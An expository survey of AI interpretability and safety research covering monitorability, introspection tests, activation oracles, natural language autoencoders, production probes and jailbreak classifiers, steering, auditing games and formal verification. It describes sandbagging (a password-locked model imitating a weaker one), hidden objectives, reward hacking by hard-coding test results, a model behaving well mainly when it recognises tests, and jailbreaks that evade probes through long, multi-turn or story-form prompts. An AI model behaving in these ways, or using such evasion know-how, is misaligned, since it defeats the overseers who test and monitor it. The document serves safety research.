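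A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. But Inc. Russia points out that the longer reasoning takes more computing power.

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK institute concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

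Training might reverse part of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards models for reasoning that lets a monitor predict their behaviour, focusing mostly on the least informative texts. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and improved it in ordinary models. The risk is that a model learns to write whatever scores well, so OpenAI tries not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It later discovered that it had accidentally graded them for several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

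### Asking the model what it notices

A person can also ask a model about its internal state. The answer is hard to check, because a model trained on human writing can describe introspection convincingly whether or not the description matches anything inside the network. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic dealt with this by inserting a known concept into the model's activations and asking the model what it noticed.

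To find a direction for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt about bread and subtracted its average activations on prompts about other words. If v is the resulting direction and h the running list at some layer, the insertion is

h′ = h + s × v

where s sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might insert a thought, and asked the model whether it noticed one and what it was about. In control trials, Lindsey inserted nothing. A report counted as a hit only if the model said that it noticed something before it had written about the concept. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

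When a concept was inserted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. It raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The model did not notice weak insertions, and strong ones made its answers incoherent. To check that an insertion did not just make the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model still answered no.

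The low false-alarm rate suggests that a positive report depends on something real inside the model. But four out of five insertions produced no correct report, even at the most favourable settings, so a model's denial is very weak evidence. One hundred control trials are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3%, which matters when the problem is rare. Suppose a worrying internal state occurs in 100 of 10,000 conversations. A model with a 20% hit rate and a 3% false-alarm rate would correctly report 20 of them and raise 297 false alarms.

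Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how self-reports can go wrong. He put an out-of-place word into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also inserted the word's concept into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The self-report evidently drew on the model's earlier activations, but the model made up the reason.

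### Activation oracles

Researchers can train a copy of a model to interpret activations instead of relying on the model's reports about itself. *Activation Oracles*, published by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues in December 2025, describes models that accept activations as part of their prompt and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher might insert an activation and ask, "What is this model's secret word?"

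The oracles are trained on questions with known answers. Because the researchers know which text produced each activation, they can ask about the topic of the text or the instructions the model had received, or have the oracle predict the words around the place the activation came from. Training rewards the correct answer, as in ordinary language-model training. A wider variety of questions made the oracles better at tasks they had not been trained on.

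Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models whose secrets they already knew. One such model had been trained to give clues about a word without saying it. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models modified in this way, but they could often recover what the modification had added. The best oracles outperformed earlier methods on three of four such tasks and roughly matched them on the other.

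Users of an oracle have to know what to ask. The oracle answers every question, including leading ones, and its answer may come from the activation, from its general knowledge or from a guess about what the question implies. It trained mostly on questions about facts that researchers could look up in the text, so it may not answer correctly about reasoning that isn't in the text.

### Natural language autoencoders

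Anthropic's method of May 2026 needs neither a question nor a labelled answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system made from copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

activation h → description → reconstruction ĥ

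The closer ĥ is to h, the higher the reward. Reinforcement learning trains the two copies together, while the model under study stays fixed. The principle is the same as for a sparse autoencoder, but a paragraph of text replaces the list of coefficients.

Researchers usually score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that always outputs the average scores 0. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 0.70 for a version that outside researchers trained on Alibaba's Qwen with 20,000 documents. A paragraph can therefore carry a large part of the information in an activation, though nearly a third of the variance is missing.

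The descriptions can be informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, they included "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model wrote it. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, one description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although there was no such suspicion in the model's text. Descriptions contained signs that the model recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of the real conversations Anthropic examined.

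The contrast with real conversations is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something in the activations, but it is less clear what. An activation from a benchmark problem may only represent that the text looks like a benchmark problem, and the verbalizer, itself a version of Claude, may turn this into a statement of suspicion. To learn whether the model acts on any suspicion, researchers would have to change the activation and watch the model's behaviour, as they do with circuits.

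Anthropic's strongest validation of natural language autoencoders used a model with a known hidden motivation. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have this motivation, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor then tried to identify the motivation without access to the training data that had instilled it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though researchers had planted a motivation for it to find.

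The verbalizer's descriptions also contain invented details. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Reinforcement learning rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true, so a false detail can survive if it conveys something useful, such as the style of a passage. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the descriptions grew more informative during training, although the reward measured only reconstruction. This is encouraging, but the method does not guarantee it.

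An invented thought is much harder to catch than an invented quotation because there is no original text to check it against. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions instead of trusting single statements, and tries to confirm them with other methods. It cannot do this for every activation, since the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each one. Describing one layer at every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take millions of tokens, which someone would then have to read.

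## Using internal evidence as a safeguard: probes in deployment and audits before release

Developers already use activations to make models more secure, mostly with methods much simpler than dictionaries or attribution graphs. Linear probes screen requests while a model is in use, and auditors can examine a new model's activations for flaws before its release. In both roles, the value of internal evidence depends on how it compares with what one can learn from the text alone.

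### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line is the logistic function. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −4 gives 0.02.

To train a probe for harmful requests, researchers run the model on requests that people have labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0) and store the activations from one layer. They leave the model itself unchanged and adjust only w and b, to lower the average of

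loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

This loss is largest for confident mistakes. If the probe gives a harmless request a 0.6 probability of being harmful, the loss is 0.9, but at a probability of 0.99 it is 4.6. Every token has its own activation, so the simplest probe for a whole text averages the totals over all tokens before applying the logistic function.

Probes need little extra compute because the model computes its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. A probe that uses every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

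### Ten harmful requests in a million

Even a very accurate probe raises mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe detects 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average it catches 9.9 harmful requests and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.01

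or about one in a hundred. Better detection would hardly help, because the probe already catches almost everything. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A service that refused every flagged request would turn away a hundred harmless users for each attacker. The usual solution is to send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate second check. If that check confirms 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about nine real and ten false alarms remain, and the second check has to process only about 1,010 of the million requests. This estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag students' questions about computer viruses, many more false alarms will get through.

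### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mostly on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a harmful request among repositories of harmless code.

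The ordinary linear probe missed 99% of such attacks, probably because it averages scores across tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score +6 and 900,000 harmless ones score −2, the average is still almost exactly −2.

Using the highest score instead causes the opposite problem, since a long text offers many chances for a stray high score. One probe that took the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it raised false alarms on 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. As a compromise, the team chose a probe that processes the activations with a small network, computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as its score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs automatically, found another design that did about as well.

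| Error rate on test data | Linear probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
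| Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. The team's overall measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and on that measure the probe came fairly close to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

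Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, and live traffic may differ. If live traffic resembled the coding requests in the table, the chosen probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million requests, so it could hardly work without a second stage. The error rate also depends heavily on the kind of attack, as the last two rows show. The design fixed the problem with long prompts but still missed many attacks that built up gradually or took the form of a story.

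### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) were separate language models that screened what went into Claude and what came out. They added 23.7% to the computing cost and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In the newer system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows each response as the model writes it. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

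z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Training a probe to judge unfinished responses takes care because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons, the ordinary loss would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the totals over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to e^z̄, where z̄ is that average. This gives little weight to positions that look harmless and much more to confident false alarms, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop the response.

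For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed 3.5% of the computing power of the older design. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. But in their comparison of systems, the older design refused only 0.073%, and a two-stage version without probes refused 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit was therefore that it reduced the computing power needed.

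The probe also improved detection. On a collection of known jailbreaks, it shared fewer errors with the Haiku classifier than a second language-model classifier did, and a probe and a classifier together caught more attacks than two classifiers. The activations evidently contained information that the classifiers had not extracted from the text.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is 500 refusals per million requests. If harmful requests were as rare as ten in a million, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes. A company may well accept those mistakes to block help with biological weapons, but they would be harder to justify for milder harms.

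### Information that the model may not use

A probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations. That is enough for a filter, which needs only a signal that correlates with harmful requests, but not for an auditor who wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the later layers use only the first. If the second entry is high whenever the text is in Spanish, a probe can detect Spanish perfectly, yet changing that entry would not affect the output. A probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the concept in its training data, such as the writing style of the harmful examples. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to compile a long catalogue of what activations contain, from parts of speech to sentence length. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider carefully which conclusions such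 findings support.

Intervening on a model's internals can show whether a behavior depends on a particular representation. If a model's refusals depend on a single direction, for example, deleting that direction should make it answer harmful requests.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, as Lindsey did to test introspection. Researchers usually find the direction by comparing activations on prompts with and without some property. Adding the direction strengthens that property, and subtracting the direction has the opposite effect.

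A prompt can often achieve the same effect as steering without access to the model's internals, but the model can read the instruction and react to it. Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) changes the weights and needs suitable data. Steering needs access to the activations but can work with very few examples, and researchers can vary its strength or switch it off at any time.

Steering with dictionary features did poorly at ordinary changes of behaviour in *AxBench* (2025), the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, but Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this result in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices. The earlier results were apparently poor less because of the features themselves than because of how researchers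 had chosen them. But a supervised procedure needs labelled examples, which dictionaries were meant to avoid.

Steering has been more useful when a model treats a test differently from real use. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a programme that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

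Here internal access revealed something that the behavioural baseline had missed completely. Prompting is a weak alternative, because a model that treats a situation as a possible test is unlikely to stop doing so when told otherwise. Realistic training data for this purpose are also hard to make. The direction came from a single pair of prompts, and dictionary features did no better. But pushing the activations away from their usual values may itself cause misbehaviour, so some of the 8% could be a side effect. DeepMind's team describes ruling this out as a core difficulty. One check is to add unrelated directions of the same strength and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

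### Games with a planted flaw

Nobody can score an ordinary audit, because nobody knows which flaws the model has. In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers plants a flaw and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting the way it was scored in training. These games are slow, and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each tool helped.

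In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses each time and succeeded if at least one was correct.

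The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best result, 58.0%, came from a tool that does not use the model's activations. In this tool, a second language model writes many different openings, and the model under study continues them as plain text without the usual chat format. A similar tool that makes the model write the user's next message reached 53.2%, and one that makes it continue an answer someone else has begun reached 51.6%.

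Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did three to four percentage points worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

Steering towards honesty reduced success the most, to 22.3% overall. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

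Internal tools made scepticism towards AI regulation easier to find in one model, but two tools that use no activations worked at least as well. Using chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which brought up features about regulation and criticism of government, the investigator found it in 8. The count was 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of the two tools that use no activations.

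In other cases the investigator failed to use good internal evidence. When a model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A stronger investigator than Haiku, which is a small model, might narrow it. The natural language autoencoders described earlier did improve an auditor's chances, though in a test with only one planted motivation.

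The best tool's success may not carry over to real audits either. It worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When these models continued raw text, they reproduced similar documents. A real flaw may not come from text that describes it. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

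### Models that hide what they can do

A model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities is *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ten methods of detecting it. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did.

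To make detection hard, the first team trained one sandbagger, Cedar, to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because a real weak model makes the same kind. The team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They judged one of the five models correctly, while tossing a coin for each would have got 2.5 right on average. They wrote that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were also at least 90% sure that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. One of these was a copy of their trusted reference, a weak model, with extra layers that did nothing.

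The investigators trained the probes by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and comparing its activations on the same kind of statements. The probes pointed to Cedar, which had clearly high scores on many tasks. But the double negatives set off false alarms in an honest model, and the investigators did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. As with the Spanish example, they could tell that the probes had found a signal, but not exactly what it represented.

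In the second phase, the investigators had 80 more hours and could train the models. They trained a model on one correct solution from a test and checked how much its score on that test improved. This restored Cedar's hidden ability, and they correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger. They also became less suspicious of one honest model but now missed the other sandbagger. This left them with two correct out of five. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have exposed the second sandbagger if there had been time to try it on the right task. However, some honest models also improved with training, so the method is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

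The most effective method therefore required being able to change the weights, but not understanding the activations. The behavioural baseline also did better against easier opponents. In a trial game without the misleading habits, transcripts and prompting exposed one sandbagger, raised some suspicion of the other and led to no false accusations.

The game's rules favoured internal methods by forbidding the first team to train its models to evade detectors that use activations. Earlier work had shown that such evasion is possible, and a malicious developer would be free to train for it. On the other hand, a model that sandbagged without being made to might reason about it in writing, which would make it easier to catch.

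### Useful tasks or full understanding

Results like these led Google DeepMind's team to stop aiming for a complete account of how a model works. Under its pragmatic programme, researchers choose a practical problem and measure their progress on a proxy task, such as finding a planted goal or stopping a model from behaving differently when it is being tested. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and steering, and develop new ones only when those fail.

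The team bases this partly on its experience with sparse autoencoders. It learned far more about them from practical tests than from months of improving their reconstructions. The team acknowledges that a practical task can mislead too. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do well on a poor benchmark but fail against a careful liar.

Some researchers think this approach gives up too much. In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding a payoff within ten years discourages deep discoveries. Another participant replies that most progress comes from modest steps.

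Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the sparse models with readable circuits, defends the older goal of mechanistic understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Understanding is also more likely to stay useful as models change.

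Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, for instance by replacing activations with values predicted from an explanation, as Tigges and colleagues did for neurons. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest of these measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. His modest next target is a fully readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

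A reply to Gao's post objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one narrow question confidently would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

For present models, the evidence favours the pragmatic side, since simple probes work in production and a direction from two prompts did as well as a large dictionary. But simple methods also failed on the hardest models in both games, where better understanding would have been most valuable. They may also get worse with use, because if developers train a model against a probe, the model may learn to hide what the probe detects. Supporters of the ambitious approach hope that understanding the mechanism would make such hiding harder, though nobody has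 yet shown this for a large model.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks. Many researchers have similarly hoped to detect deception this way. They argue that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could write whatever its examiners want to read, but that faking its internal computation would be much harder. On this view, reliable safety would have to come from interpretability.

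In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a personal essay from May 2025, Nanda rejects this argument, which he used to accept. He agrees that behaviour is unreliable evidence but thinks people hold interpretability to a lower standard. Its tools make errors and miss features. Models also seem to contain a long tail of untidy, half-learned mechanisms alongside the clean ones researchers describe. Ruling out deception would require showing that no deceptive mechanism exists anywhere in a model, and Nanda asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of it would be enough.

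He expects neither approach to provide highly reliable safeguards (something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe) against AI far more capable than people. He is not very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people would not.

Nanda still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, particularly if it fails in different cases from the others. If behavioural tests and an internal check each miss 20% of deceptive models, together they miss 4% if their failures are unrelated and 20% if they fail on the same models. Anthropic could measure this overlap for its probe and classifier because it had thousands of known jailbreaks. For deceptive models, researchers have mostly had to test on flaws they planted themselves, so they do not know how much the failures would overlap in a model that had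 learned to deceive on its own.

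## Proving properties of a network

Formal verification can cover inputs that no test or monitor has met. To verify a network f, researchers choose a set X of inputs and a set S of forbidden outputs, then try to prove that

f(x) is not in S, for every x in X.

For a classifier that reads road signs, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in each pixel, and S might contain every output that ranks some other sign first. There are too many of these images to test one by one, so a verifier calculates a region that is certain to contain every output the network can produce from X. If the region lies entirely outside S, that proves the property. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the region may include outputs that the network never produces from X.

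### Two neurons, worked through

Let x₁ and x₂ each take any value between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 2, and y must lie between 0 and 4. The true range is 0 to 2. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once, but the method bounds each neuron without accounting for their shared input.

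This slack compounds over layers. Take two copies of the network with separate inputs, subtract 1 from each output, and feed the two results into a third copy. Each result lies between −1 and 1, so the final output still lies between 0 and 2, but interval bounds give −1 to 3 for each result and 0 to 10 for the final output. After k such levels, the upper bound is 3ᵏ + 1. At ten levels it is 59,050, while the true maximum is still 2.

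*Linear relaxation* keeps track of some of what intervals forget. If a ReLU's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is a straight line, and straight lines can be added without losing the link to the inputs. Here l is −2 and u is 2, so the line is s/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

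The x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3.

To tighten the bound further, a verifier can split the problem into cases. If both neurons are active, y is 2x₁. If only one is, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if neither is, y is 0. None of these can exceed 2, so the bound is now exact. But n neurons can give 2ⁿ cases, so the ten-level network, with 2,046 neurons, could have more than 10^600. Modern verifiers therefore use branch and bound, splitting a neuron only where the relaxed bounds are too loose to determine whether the property holds.

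One can also shorten the proof for the ten-level network by proving the range of 0 to 2 for a single copy and reusing that result at every level. This works because the copies at each level have separate inputs. In an ordinary network, all the neurons in a layer usually share the same inputs.

### Why some networks defeat every verifier

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this kind is NP-hard. One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, called 3-SAT, each variable is true (1) or false (0), and each clause names three conditions of which at least one must hold. The clause "a is true, or b is true, or c is false" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. For such values, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so each variable gets two more neurons that compute

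ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1)

Between 0 and 1, this quantity is zero only at the two ends. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that could quickly settle every such question could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and with them every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think this is impossible. Because a claimed counterexample is also quick to check, finding one is NP-complete.

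Like the results on finding the smallest circuit, this concerns the worst case. A particular network may be easy to verify, especially if few of its neurons can switch between active and inactive across the chosen inputs.

### The networks that verifiers handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of the field's annual competition. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Its 18 test properties covered input changes ranging from a change to a single pixel to small changes in all 150,528 input values, with a total time limit of six hours. The network's inclusion does not mean that the tools could prove all 18 properties.

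The difficulty of verifying a network depends only partly on its number of weights. Some networks with more than 60 million weights had just two to five inputs that could vary, so verifiers had a much smaller range of inputs to cover. Attention makes verification harder. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers used two networks, each with under 80,000 weights and two or three layers. The designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component so that verifiers might succeed. Both networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

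Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that it would still classify 66.0% of all the photographs correctly after any change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel value. For changes of up to 8 levels, the figures for a network with the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even on networks trained this way, the leading verifier failed to finish about 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each.

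A proof may also not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. The organisers needed special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that whether they counted depended on rounding.

One benchmark concerned language, though the verified network was not a language model. A separate model first turned each sentence into 30 numbers. A network with 128 hidden neurons then judged, for example, whether the user was asking if they were talking to a robot. Researchers generated paraphrases of a question and drew the smallest box around the points representing them. The verifiers' task was to prove that the small network gave the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof doesn't cover a paraphrase that falls outside the box.

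### Randomised smoothing

A different method scales to large classifiers because it never looks inside them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in 2019. Given a classifier f, one defines a smoothed classifier g that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the class f chooses most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the top class has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class has a probability of at most p_B. Then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

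R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

The guarantee applies to g, not to the original classifier f, and each answer from g takes many runs of f. Because p_A is estimated from samples, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. The certified distances are short. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, would shift each value by about a third of one brightness level.

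Text has no direct equivalent of adding slight noise to pixels. Researchers have adapted the idea by deleting or replacing tokens, but an attacker who rewrites a whole request as a story changes far more than a few tokens.

### Bounds on what a language model will write

A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^150 possible responses of 32 tokens. Three recent approaches are designed to prove properties of this distribution.

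The most practical method is the verifier in *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). It takes one prompt and a rule that a program can check, and bounds the probability that the model's response obeys the rule. BEAVER grows a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. This order provably needs the fewest runs of the model to reach a given precision. If the program has confirmed that responses with a total probability of 0.55 obey the rule and that others with a total of 0.15 break it, the true probability of obeying lies between 0.55 and 0.85, whatever the remaining responses contain.

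Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights and called a prompt risky if the model would break the rule more than 10% of the time. Of 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, they proved that 279 were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe, while 20 remained undecided. For Qwen3-4B, they proved that 54 were risky and 142 were safe. On a task about insecure code, between 120 and 161 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

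BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on the toxicity task as a sampling method held to the same standard of certainty. This somewhat overstates its practical advantage. On average, toxic responses made up more than three quarters of Llama's response probability on these prompts, so a few dozen samples could establish the risk with only a tiny chance of error. Certainty is more valuable for proving a prompt safe, because samples can miss rare failures.

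The proofs assume access to the model's next-token probabilities, standard sampling settings, and responses cut off at 16 or 32 tokens. An agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer, and the tree grows quickly with length. Each proof also covers only one prompt. To cover many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled from a large set of adversarial prompts and concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in a privacy task were risky for every model. This result doesn't cover prompts an attacker might write outside that set.

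The researchers also applied BEAVER to the answers two reasoning models gave after a chain of thought. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for harmful responses too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. They find a direction for harmful responses, as researchers do for steering, and use it to choose which branches of the response tree to explore. They add up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses they find, which gives a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less but the bound is still valid, so interpretability can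 contribute to a proof even when it is unreliable.

In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, sampling found no harmful response to a dangerous request, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of such a response. With the same number of generated tokens, the new method proved that this probability was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one response in 2.4 million. The team also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The method can prove that a model can give a harmful response, but not that such responses are rare, because the upper limit still comes from sampling. In this test, the upper limit was more than 100,000 times the lower one.

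A more ambitious approach is to translate a language model into a *weighted automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads a text and multiplies the weights of its moves. Computer scientists have long known how to compare such machines and check their properties, and a faithful translation would let them use the same methods on the model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) sketches such a translation. It rewrites the attention step as a running calculation, then fits an automaton to a table of the model's outputs for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length.

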